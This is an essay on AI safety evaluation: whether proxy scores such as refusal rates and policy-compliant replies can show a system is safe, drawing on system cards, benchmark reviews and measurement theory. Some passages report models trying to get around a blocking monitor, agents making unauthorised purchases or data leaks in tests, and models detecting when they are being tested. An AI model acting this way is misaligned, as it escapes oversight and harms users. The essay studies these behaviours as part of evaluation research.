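# Can an AI system be shown to be safe by measuring proxies when the harms that matter are not measured?

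## What is claimed when an AI system is called safe because its test results are good?

AI safety evaluation means testing artificial intelligence systems for their potential to cause harm. Most systems tested today are built on large language models, programs that learn to write by processing very large amounts of text. Many of these systems can now also search the web, run code and operate other software. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes the chat assistant ChatGPT, test each new model before release and publish the results. Other people then rely on those results. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that fixed tests inform decisions to release a model, marketing, guidelines for buyers and debates about public policy.

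Safety tests usually measure proxies for harm, such as how often a model refuses a dangerous request, and seldom measure harm itself. Harm comes later, to people the developer may never hear about, and a developer who waited to measure it would have let it happen. Older industries also use proxies. Aircraft makers run simulations before anyone flies, and drug companies run staged laboratory tests before anyone takes a pill. There is nothing wrong with measuring a proxy, but it is hard to know what conclusions a good result justifies.

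### The basic terms

Suppose a fraudster asks a publicly available language model to write emails that will trick pensioners out of their savings. The money the pensioners lose is a *target harm*, the damage to people or institutions that an evaluation is meant to inform its readers about. The developer can't observe that loss in a laboratory, but can send the model a few hundred requests for scam emails and count the refusals. The refusal rate is then a *proxy*, a quantity measured in place of a harm that is not measured. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models go wrong, uses "proxy" in nearly the same sense, for a score from which people draw conclusions about something broader.

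A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an advanced AI system is safe, takes this definition from safety engineering and distinguishes a hazard from a *risk*, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A model that will write a convincing scam email on request is a hazard even if no fraudster ever asks. The size of the risk depends on how many fraudsters ask and what their victims lose.

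The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines the two most common kinds of test, benchmarks and red teaming. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks scored in a standard way, so that different models' results can be compared. If the developer saves those few hundred scam requests and gives them to every new model, they form a small benchmark. In *red teaming*, people (or, increasingly, other programs) try to make the model misbehave by any means they can think of. For example, if the model refuses to write a scam email, a red-teamer might ask for the same email as a scene in a novel.

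A *system card* is a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe the tests and their results. For example, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 with a model that it describes as the most capable it has released to the public. The card covers refusals, resistance to manipulation, answers to health questions and the model's conduct when it works on its own.

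### Which harms the word "safe" covers

People in the field disagree about what AI safety is, and the definition determines how much the tests would have to show. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a simple account, the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition ranks no kind of harm above another, so research on bias or privacy counts on the same terms as research on large-scale terrorism or on AI agents that act against human interests.

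Harding and Kirk-Giannini contrast this broad definition with two narrower views. One uses "AI safety" only for catastrophes that future systems might cause, and the other treats the field as a branch of engineering. They argue against the first view that these catastrophes share causes with other harms. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text, and a field that studied only the bomb-making instructions would miss the connection. They also address the worry that a broad definition would take resources away from work on catastrophes. They reply that this work can still come first, but only if it has the best case for reducing harm. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that people can compare the merits of projects across very different harms, which is hardest when nobody has measured one of the harms.

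Their definition describes a field of research. It takes one more step to get to a claim about a system, a step they do not take themselves but which seems natural: if AI safety concerns harm of every kind, a safe system is one that causes acceptably little harm of any kind. This makes life harder for anyone who wants to argue from test results. Where "safe" means only "will not help to cause a catastrophe", a developer can hope to list the relevant harms and test for each. On the broad meaning the list is long, and nobody has finished writing it. (It does have limits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out questions about who may legitimately hold power, for instance, because these are not naturally questions about reducing harm.)

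### An assistant for people in distress

Some people turn to chat assistants when they are in distress. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in any given week 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent expressed suicidal intent, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the assistant, as Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported. ChatGPT has so many users that Platformer put the number of people concerned in the millions.

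OpenAI also began to publish scores on two new tests in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). One test covers mental health, meaning conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. The other covers emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. In both, a language model checks the assistant's replies against OpenAI's written policy. Between the August and October versions of the assistant, the share of acceptable results rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on mental health and from 0.507 to 0.976 on emotional reliance. OpenAI built the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low August scores do not show how often the assistant failed in ordinary use.

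By the following summer the tests had become more demanding. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, describes tests in which simulated users hold long conversations and adapt to the assistant's replies, and every reply is graded. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind ChatGPT, complied with the policy in 98.1 percent of replies in conversations about mental health, 96.1 percent in those about emotional reliance and 90.1 percent in those about self-harm.

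All of these numbers describe replies. Even for emotional reliance, the grader checks whether a message breaks the policy on dependence, and nobody follows a person to see whether dependence grows. Weidinger and colleagues think the risks of sustained, personal use call for studies that follow the same people over time, and in 2025 they judged that researchers had published too few.

A simplified version of this case, which I will call the distress assistant, illustrates the general problem. The developer has a policy on what the assistant may write to someone in crisis, runs thousands of simulated conversations, and reports that a low share of replies break the policy. Meanwhile, some users come to depend on the assistant over several months and see less of their friends and doctors. Others tell it about a delusion, which gets worse with every week of patient, friendly conversation. The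 developer measures neither outcome, and every reply in those months may comply with the policy.

### The inference in four premises

Someone who moves from the distress assistant's good scores to the word "safe" is relying on an argument like this:

1. The proxies look good.
2. Each proxy tracks its target harm.
3. The harms that have proxies are all the harms that matter.
4. The test conditions resemble the conditions of use.

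Therefore, the system is safe.

Few people write this argument out in full. "Good" in the first premise has to mean good enough that, if the other premises hold, the remaining harm would be rare or mild enough to accept, and somebody has to choose that threshold. With "good" defined this way, the conclusion follows from the four premises. But most of the numbers in a system card are evidence about the first premise, and the other three need different kinds of evidence.

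The second premise concerns the link between a number and a harm. For the distress assistant it amounts to the claim that when fewer replies break the policy, fewer people get hurt. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, give the plainest reason for doubt: halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the harm it does. Nor can the score reveal its own failure. As *EvalSafetyGap* points out, to find out that a proxy and its target have come apart, one needs a separate measurement of the target. A developer could run the reply test ten thousand more times and know no more about the injured than before. (Psychologists discuss this link under the name of construct validity, and medical researchers, when they ask whether a blood test can stand in for a heart attack, under that of surrogate endpoints.)

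The third premise concerns *coverage*, or how many of the harms that matter have anything measured for them. Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that a benchmark shows how thoroughly an attacker has searched a set of harms that the developers fixed in advance, and that no human or automated attacker working inside that set can see a harm they left out. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent evaluate only known, predefined risks. That figure shows where the effort goes, but because it counts benchmarks, it doesn't measure the share of harms that have a test.

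The fourth premise can fail in either direction, since a model can do worse or better in a test than in real use. In simulated self-harm conversations, 90.1 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies were in compliance, compared with 96.7 percent of its predecessor's, yet OpenAI observed no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model on live traffic. The opposite error is more worrying. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real deployment, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

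Some cases fall on the border between the second and third premises. Gaikwad finds that prompts in other languages bring out harms that English benchmarks miss. Gaikwad calls this a gap in coverage, but one could also say that the harm was already on the list and that the test conditions, being in English, did not resemble use. The label matters little here. It matters more to keep the two premises separate, because either can fail while the other holds, and people easily confuse them when they complain that the tests "miss something".

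Suppose self-harm is the only harm that matters with the distress assistant and the reply score is its proxy, so the third premise holds by assumption. The developer then trains the assistant to answer any mention of suicide with a hotline number and a polite end to the conversation. Nearly every reply complies with the policy, and the score goes up. Users who wanted to talk learn to avoid mentioning suicide, and as many people hurt themselves as before, so only the second premise fails.

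Or suppose that the score tracks self-harm perfectly, so every drop in policy-breaking replies brings a matching drop in injuries. A user talks to the assistant every night for five months. Its replies are kind and within the policy, but by the end she has stopped seeing her friends. The third premise fails in this case, even though the second holds for every proxy the developer has.

Something like this second case happened in car safety. Weidinger and colleagues describe how the European idea of "crashworthiness" expanded to include pedestrians and cyclists. A crash test could predict a driver's injuries perfectly and still give no information about injuries to people the car hits.

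The two failures also need different fixes. For the first, the developer could follow a sample of users and check whether the reply score predicts what happens to them. For the second, somebody has to recognize dependence as a harm and start measuring it. Even a flawless study of the link between replies and self-harm would not help with the second failure unless self-harm and dependence rise and fall together, which the study did not test.

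### Four claims that sound alike

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless and proposes asking which claims each evaluation establishes. This is a good habit because people who call a system safe may be making any of at least four claims, which need very different amounts of support.

The claim that a system passed a particular test needs only the first premise. In one test of GPT-6 Astra, a monitoring program blocks a command, and the evaluators watch whether the model tries to get around the block. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5 percent of runs at its highest effort setting, while Astra never tried. These results are true of those runs whatever one believes about harm in the world.

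The claim that "no harm was found" may be weaker than it sounds, because it can be true when nobody looked for harm. The developer of the distress assistant could truthfully report that the evaluation found no case of worsening delusion, even if nobody had checked for one. Evaluators who do look for failures can still miss them. OpenAI cautions that a model that never broke a restriction in the company's own tests may still break one elsewhere.

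"It is safer than before" is a comparison, which is in one way easier to support, because a proxy that understates harm by the same amount for two models can still put them in the right order. But a system can be safer than its predecessor and still not be safe. In simulated workplaces, with the default instructions about when to ask the user for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol produced an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 8.0 percent of tests, and Astra did so in 3.0 percent. This is a large improvement on tasks that OpenAI had deliberately made treacherous, but Astra still failed some of them. A comparison also covers only the respects in which the systems were compared. OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor for misconduct than Sol's. A new version of the distress assistant could be warmer and more attentive,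 and as a result break the policy less often but make more people dependent on it.

The claim "it is safe" depends on all four premises, whether it is made in plain words or in a formal certificate. The developer of the distress assistant has evidence for one. To support the others, the developer would have to know what happened to the users, have some reason to think the list of harms was complete, and show that simulated people in crisis behave enough like real ones.

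## How do developers and evaluators choose what to measure?

The developer of the distress assistant chose to measure policy-breaking replies, but could have measured many other things, such as how many hours people spend talking to it at night or whether they still keep their doctor's appointments. Evaluators seldom write down how they make this kind of choice, but it involves six steps. They name a harm, describe how the system could lead to it, pick a point along that path that they can test, build a task around that point, score the outputs, and set a threshold for acceptable scores.

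*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar chain, taken from safety engineering. It starts with an *attribute*, an observable property of a system, such as the rate at which a lending program approves applicants from two groups. A *criterion* sets the limits within which the attribute should stay, for instance that the two rates should be equal. When the attribute leaves those limits there is a hazard, and harm may follow (here, people are denied loans they should have had). A reader of test results has to reason along this chain to the harm, while a test designer works backwards from the harm and has to leave something out at every step.

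### A worked case: biological weapons

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tests them for help with biological weapons. The harm it wants to prevent is people dying because someone built a weapon with a model's help. Anthropic uses two thresholds. CB-1 covers help with making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new kinds. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

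To cause this harm, an attacker has to settle on a design, get the materials, produce the weapon and release it. Which of these stages to test depends on what holds attackers back. For CB-2, Anthropic takes this to be expertise. According to MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the CB-2 decision on an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, a model crosses the threshold if it lets a well-resourced team do without the extremely specialised experts that a novel weapon would require. The assessment therefore tests whether a model can replace expert researchers or speed them up a lot, on the assumption that the attacker already has enough money.

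Developers can't test whether a model helps people build a weapon by having them build one, so they use substitutes. The tests in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 include questions about bioweapons, long virology tasks, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, red teaming by experts, and trials of how much the model helps people planning to acquire a weapon. Anthropic could not rule out from the results that Opus 4 gave dangerous help, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

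Many such tests are now too easy for newer models. *Section 2* (2026), an outside summary of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the model saturates many of the concrete evaluations, meaning that it scores too close to the maximum for the score to be very informative. Anthropic had by then revised its policy to put less weight on thresholds that rule a capability in or out, and more on an overall assessment of risk. The remaining evaluation work for CB-2 is largely done by people. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR could find was an RNA sequence design task from May 2026.

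An exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November, shows the human work involved. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results. Participants used the model to work on one of two scenarios, about rare earths or bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and teams submitted reports. Graders scored the reports for feasibility, and no report produced with any model has yet scored above 3 out of 10. The graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but poor at judging how new an idea was and which technical details mattered.

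All of these figures are expert opinions expressed as numbers. The feasibility score is a grader's view of a plan that nobody will carry out. The number of days saved is an estimate, because nobody did the same work without the model. Only a controlled trial, like the one researchers have run with novices in a real laboratory, can observe such a difference. The final decision is also an opinion. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but he complains that readers don't know what number would have reached it.

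Anthropic compares each model with the one before rather than against a number. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes the same reasoning for Opus 5, which Anthropic compared with Mythos 5. This reasoning is sensible for any single comparison but gets weaker over a long series, because many modest improvements can add up to a large one without any single comparison looking alarming. The estimate of days saved nearly doubled between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, but the decision stayed the same. The threshold can also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy.

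The judgement may still be right, because a virologist who can see why a plan would fail in the lab probably understands the danger better than anyone could from quiz results. But an outsider who wants to check the conclusion has to trust the virologist.

### What the public benchmarks cover

Few evaluators can assemble teams of phage experts. Most published safety tests are benchmarks that anyone can run on a model in an afternoon, and Yu and colleagues' review of 210 of them is the best available evidence of what their designers chose to measure. The reviewers searched conference papers and preprints for words such as "safety", "bias" and "red teaming" together with "benchmark", and coded the benchmarks by hand. They stopped finding new patterns after 160 benchmarks and continued to 210 to make sure. A second author cross-checked each author's coding, and they settled disagreements by discussion.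 This method is good for finding out what kinds of practice exist, but it doesn't produce a random sample, and Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the counts as indicative trends.

To see which harms the designers had in mind, the reviewers asked whether people are aware of each risk and whether they understand it.

| Kind of risk | Meaning | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented risks that evaluators already monitor | Toxic replies to a fixed set of prompts | 170 |
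| Known unknowns | Risks that people expect but do not fully understand | New ways around a model's refusals | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Risks that other fields have documented and safety tests overlook | Failures on data unlike the training data | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | Herding among several models that interact | 2 |

Nobody can write a test for a harm that nobody has thought of, so the two benchmarks in the bottom row are there because of their methods. One used test questions written by a language model and the other let several models interact, and both turned up behaviour that researchers had not anticipated. Such behaviour becomes a known risk once someone reports it, so this row will always be short. The five "unknown knowns" are more embarrassing, because researchers elsewhere had already described these problems and almost nobody who designed a safety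 benchmark had included them.

The later steps lose information as well. In 143 of the benchmarks (68 percent), the test ends after the model answers one message. Such a test could catch the distress assistant encouraging suicide, but not a dependence that takes five months to develop. In 166 (79 percent), the main or only result is a pass/fail rate, which counts an insult and a recipe for poison equally. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and in only 14 of those did the designers justify the degrees, for example with earlier research or an industry standard. In the other 22, they used their own judgement, took labels from a language model, or gave no reason.

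Rismani and colleagues found a similar concentration in an older and broader literature. They collected 791 measures of ethical qualities in AI systems from 257 papers, most of them published between 2017 and 2023, and identified the hazard and harm each measure relates to. About 90 percent of the measures concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. The rest cover seven other principles, including dignity, autonomy and sustainability. More than half of all the measures assess the model itself and 43 percent assess its outputs, while only a quarter assess interactions between the system and its user. All the measures of dignity, solidarity and autonomy are in that quarter, which makes sense, since a loss of dignity can't be observed by examining the model alone.

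Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that their mapping involves a good deal of interpretation, because they often had to infer the harm from a paper that described only a measurement. They also found little guidance on thresholds, so a developer who obtains a fairness score often can't tell from the paper what score would mean the product needs to change.

### Weighting failures by how often people ask

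A refusal rate gives no indication of how often anyone makes the request. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction, which they call a calibrated frequency:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

The first factor is the share of requests of a given kind that the model fails to refuse, and the second is the share of real queries that are of that kind. The example uses Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024 that is too old to be evidence about current systems. Its refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the shares of real queries come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real user queries.

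Two rows of their main table do not follow from the formula. For violence they print a refusal rate of 0.806 and a prevalence of 0.0079, which gives 0.194 × 0.0079, or about 0.0015, but the printed result is 0.0115. For sexual content they print 0.848 and 0.0593, which gives about 0.009, and the printed result is 0.0012. Their appendix has the likely explanation. There the rate of 0.806 belongs to sexual content and 0.848 to violence, so it seems that the two categories' refusal rates and results changed places in the main table. With the appendix's rates, the formula gives these values:

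| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.000011 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.0079 | 0.0012 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.0593 | 0.0115 | 11,500 |

The refusal rates are all between 80 and 98 percent, but the last column varies by a factor of about a thousand. Most of that variation comes from prevalence, since sexual content appears more than a hundred times as often as self-harm.

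The result is still a proxy because it estimates how often users get answers to requests the model should have refused, not how much harm those answers do. One such answer to a suicidal person may do more damage than a thousand explicit stories. The estimate is also accurate only if the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts.

Yu and colleagues add severity in a small benchmark about American teenagers who ask a chat assistant for help with their mental health. For each model, they combine the estimated number of conversations, the severity of the scenario and how far the replies fall short of competent counselling into an estimated burden. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good reply in 12.5 percent of cases. But the estimated burden for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as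 large, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Per conversation, the burden was lower for GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 0.34, than for Claude Sonnet 5, at about 0.52. A parent choosing an assistant would want the burden per conversation, while a health ministry would probably want the total. Yu and colleagues note that neither figure counts injured teenagers.

Their attempt to estimate harm in dollars shows how easily the thing being measured can change along the way. They start from a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, another old model, complied with 0.6 percent of the adversarial requests for copyrighted material. They multiply this by the share of real queries that look adversarial (about 1 percent), the share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit (about 0.2 percent), 3.65 million queries a year and typical damages of 31,591 dollars. The product is roughly 14,000 dollars a year, which they round to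 the nearest power of ten and offer only as an illustration. This is the amount the platform would expect to pay, but a writer whose book the model copied loses something whether or not anyone sues.

### How benchmark developers see their work

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who have built safety benchmarks in universities or companies. They recruited this small sample through social media and their own professional networks, so the interviews can show that some benchmark builders hold a view, but not how common it is.

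The developers described sensible purposes for a public benchmark, such as comparing models and holding companies to account, but they often did not know whether anyone used theirs. One put his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether another developer had adopted it. Those who worked in industry based their own safety decisions on red teaming, user logs and user feedback, which they could keep adapting to the product. They did not use published benchmarks for these decisions. One interviewee suspected that companies publish safety benchmarks partly for public relations.

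If this is typical, the gaps that Yu and colleagues found are in the public evidence. A company may know much more from its logs about harms to its users than any benchmark could reveal, or it may know nothing about them. Outsiders can't tell which, because companies rarely share these internal evaluations.

Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He gave each dataset an expiry date because he thought models soon learn any published question in training. The other four had never updated theirs and had no plans to, because updates took money and time and nobody seemed to be waiting for them. One of these four cited Goodhart's law, by which a measure loses its value once people aim at it.

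### Why harms go unmeasured

Some harms take so long to appear that a newer model is out by then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and the company announced the next version in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) ten weeks later, on 9 November. A five-month study of Mythos 5.1's users that began on the day of its release would end in February, twelve weeks after Mythos 5.2 went on sale. The results might still apply to Mythos 5.2, but the researchers would have to argue that they do.

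Good measurement also takes a lot of work. One of the developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling before his mental-health experts agreed well enough on what counted as harmful, and he found it extremely hard to get them all together. Sending a few hundred saved prompts to a new model takes almost no effort by comparison. Drawing on earlier research, Rismani and colleagues write that convenience, precedent and available tools drive the choice of measures in practice more than systematic reasoning does.

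Sometimes a test would cause the harm it is meant to measure. This is clearly true for weapons, and it is also true for the distress assistant, because no ethics board would let a researcher randomly assign suicidal teenagers to an assistant that might make them worse.

Even when a harm has clearly occurred, its cause can be hard to trace. A pensioner who loses her savings to a scam email doesn't know whether an AI system wrote it, or which one. A woman who stops seeing her friends after five months of using an AI assistant may have been withdrawing from them before she started. To tell whether the assistant contributed, a researcher would need to know how similar people fared without it.

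These obstacles hinder people who already know what they want to measure, and they can often find a proxy. Without an agreed definition, it is harder to get that far. The developer with the mental-health experts reported that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm within their own field. Another interviewee pointed out that stereotypes differ between regions, so a list drawn up in one country will miss some insults that matter in another. She wanted benchmarks to record the range of opinion instead of forcing agreement. This is more honest, but it leaves a developer without a single number for setting a threshold.

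Some harms also go unmeasured because no one is responsible for measuring them. A model's developer tests the model, and the company that builds a companion app on it tests the app, but a user may come to depend on the combination. Rismani and colleagues note more generally that harm can arise from interactions between a system's parts even when each part works as intended, and few of the measures they collected look at such interactions. A harm won't get even a bad proxy until someone decides that measuring it is their job. OpenAI published its first scores for emotional reliance almost three years after ChatGPT's public release.

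## When does a test score measure what it is named after?

OpenAI's emotional reliance score is named after something that happens to people, but it measures only the assistant's replies. Psychologists have long had the same problem with tests of intelligence and anxiety. They use the word *construct* for the attribute a score is supposed to measure, which nobody can observe directly. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measurement of its construct.

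Benchmark designers often provide little of this evidence. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) summarises a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a contested definition of what they measured or gave none, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, only 16 percent of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A benchmark may still be good without an argument that it measures what it is meant to, but readers have to guess what its score means.

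### What a safety score could mean

The physicist Percy Bridgman created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and every existing pressure gauge broke down. This made him wonder what "pressure" meant where no one could measure it. In 1927 he answered that any concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", a view known as *operationalism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains that length measured with a ruler and length measured with light signals are then strictly two concepts, although Bridgman allowed them to share a name if they agree wherever both methods work.

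For an operationalist, a mental-health score of 98.1 percent means only that the grader passed 98.1 percent of the replies. This makes every test valid automatically. A developer who defines safety as passing the developer's own test can never be wrong about safety, but the developer's safety claims then give no information about injuries. Bridgman later admitted that his slogan went too far. Under a milder version of the idea, which is still useful, two procedures should keep separate names until someone has shown that they agree. For example, a refusal rate from multiple-choice questions and one from free conversation may turn out to be different things.

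The *representational theory of measurement* asks more of a number. It requires relations among numbers to mirror relations among the things measured, as "greater than" among numbers mirrors "longer than" among rods. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies this to AI systems with the relation "is at least as capable as". For a safety score the relation would be "is at least as safe as", and it is not obvious that this relation puts systems in order. Suppose that three models rank as follows on three kinds of harm:

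| Model | Weapons | Distress | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Second | Worst |
| B | Second | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Second |

If "safer" means safer on most kinds of harm, then A is safer than B, B is safer than C, and C is safer than A. If each system gets a single score, the scores can't match all three comparisons. The developer can rank the systems by weighting each kind of harm, but the ranking then depends on the weights.

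Even when scores can be meaningfully ordered, arithmetic on them may be meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. A failure rate has a real zero, so one model can fail half as often as another, but Yu and colleagues' warning still applies, because the model that fails half as often does not necessarily cause half as much harm.

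Since the early 2000s, many philosophers have preferred *model-based* accounts, which Tal (2013) helped to describe. These accounts separate an instrument's reading from the measurement, which is a claim about the object. To get from the reading to the measurement, a scientist needs a model of how the instrument, the object and the surroundings interact. For example, a metal ruler expands in the heat, so a careful engineer corrects the reading for temperature.

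A safety test needs corrections too. Suppose the grader passes 96 percent of the distress assistant's replies. If it wrongly fails 2 percent of good replies and wrongly passes 5 percent of bad ones, then about 2 percent of the replies are bad. If it never fails a good reply but passes half of the bad ones, the same pass rate means 8 percent are bad. The model-based view seems the most useful of the three for safety testing, because evaluators who use it have to state their assumptions about the grader, the simulated users and the difference between a test and real use. But they can measure the grader's error rates only if they already know which replies are bad.

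### Checking a thermometer without knowing the temperature

Physicists once had the same difficulty with measuring temperature. Liquids expand at different rates as they get warmer, and in 1896 Ernst Mach asked which of them expands evenly. Answering this requires comparing a liquid's volume with its temperature, but measuring the temperature requires a thermometer, which relies on some liquid's expansion. Philosophers call this the *coordination problem*. Mach thought scientists could only settle it by convention.

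In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes how physicists got further with temperature. They started from sensation, since anyone can feel that boiling water is hotter than ice, and looked for *fixed points*, events that always happen at the same temperature. Boiling was less fixed than they had hoped, because water in some vessels gets well above its usual boiling point before it boils. The temperature of the steam above the water was much steadier, so they used that instead.

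A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at two fixed points, in ice and in steam, can disagree halfway between them. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault dealt with this by comparing thermometers of the same kind with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different glass disagreed, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed. This was a good reason to trust mercury less, though it did not prove that air gives the true temperature. At each stage physicists used a rough instrument to build a better one, then used the better one to correct the first.

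Safety testing has a few candidates for fixed points, which are systems whose correct score is known in advance. A model with no safety training will answer almost any dangerous request, so a refusal test that gives it a high score must be broken. A program that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate. It is a fixed point for refusal but not for safety, because it would also refuse a suicidal user who asks for help.

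Systems with a known record of injuries would be more useful for checking a test. If one version of the distress assistant had hurt more of its users than another, a valid test should rate that version as less safe. This check would require outcome data, which evaluators usually lack. Clinical experts could instead supply examples of harmful replies, if they could agree on which replies were harmful.

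Even with good fixed points, most of the work of calibrating a test would remain, because the models that companies release today fall between the extremes. Two tests could both give the untrained model a terrible score and still score every product on the market differently. Bridgman's rule about overlapping ranges could help when designers replace a benchmark that has become too easy with a harder one. They can check whether the new test ranks the older models as the old test did.

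### What makes a test valid

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to validate tests that have no fixed points to check them against. They thought that a construct, the trait a test is meant to measure, gets its meaning from its expected relations with other things, and that evidence for the test accumulates as these expectations come true. An emotional-reliance score, for instance, should get worse when a developer trains the assistant to flatter people. It should also agree with other tests of reliance, have little to do with skill at mathematics, and be somewhat related to what happens to users. If one expectation fails, either the test or the theory behind it may be wrong, and finding out which takes further evidence.

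In 1989, Samuel Messick brought the various kinds of evidence together into a single judgement. On his unified view, validity is a property of how people interpret scores and act on them, and a validator must also consider the consequences of using the test. The same refusal score could therefore be valid for finding faults in a new model but not for certifying it. Michael Kane turned this view into a procedure in which whoever uses a score should write down each step from the observed answers to the final decision, then support the weakest steps. The four-premise inference from the distress assistant's test scores to the word "safe" is an argument of this kind.

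According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Denny Borsboom defines a test as valid for an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A correlation is not enough. Taller children tend to know more words, but measuring height is not a valid test of vocabulary, because differences in vocabulary don't cause differences in height.

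A score for "safety" seems unlikely to meet this condition. The harm a system causes depends on who uses it and for what, so the same model may be safe as a coding tool and dangerous as a companion. Probably no single attribute inside the model varies with both the user and the use. A tendency to refuse dangerous requests is a better candidate, because developers deliberately train it into their models.

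Calling a system "safe" is also partly a value judgement. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova uses the term *mixed claims* for scientific hypotheses that presuppose such a judgement. For example, a researcher must decide what is good for people before finding that a policy raises well-being. An evaluator must likewise decide which effects count as harm, and how much harm is acceptable, before finding that a system is safe. Alexandrova thinks scientists can still study mixed claims if they state the value judgements openly and let others dispute them. She accepts construct validation in principle, but complains that researchers who measure happiness often avoid theorising about it and rely on what respondents believe. A benchmark designer does something similar by giving a grader a list of forbidden replies without explaining why they are harmful.

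### Is "harmful refusal" one attribute?

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested whether a general tendency to refuse dangerous requests exists. They used data from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. Four of its datasets might measure this tendency, but models passed between 92 and 94 percent of the items in three of them, which left too little variation to study. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67 percent.

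The audit covered 81 models and 398 HarmBench prompts. Of the prompts, 199 are plain harmful requests, 99 are requests placed within a longer scenario and 100 are requests for copyrighted text. Two language models had graded every reply, and the researchers counted a pass only when both gave full marks.

They then fitted a statistical model from *item response theory*, which psychologists use to analyse exams. In its basic form, the probability that model *i* passes prompt *j* is

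P(pass) = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to refuse, b is the prompt's difficulty, a is how sharply the prompt separates strong from weak models, and σ converts any number into a probability. If a single tendency explains all the answers, one θ per model should predict them about as well as several would. The researchers tested this by fitting four-fifths of the results and trying to predict the rest.

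Separate tendencies for plain, contextual and copyright prompts predicted the results better than a single θ. The best version with a single θ had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322, which corresponds to giving the actual result a typical probability of 72 percent. With the three separate tendencies, the error fell to 0.258, which corresponds to 77 percent. Dividing the prompts into seven subjects, such as cybercrime and harassment, gave almost the same error, so the data do not determine exactly how many tendencies there are.

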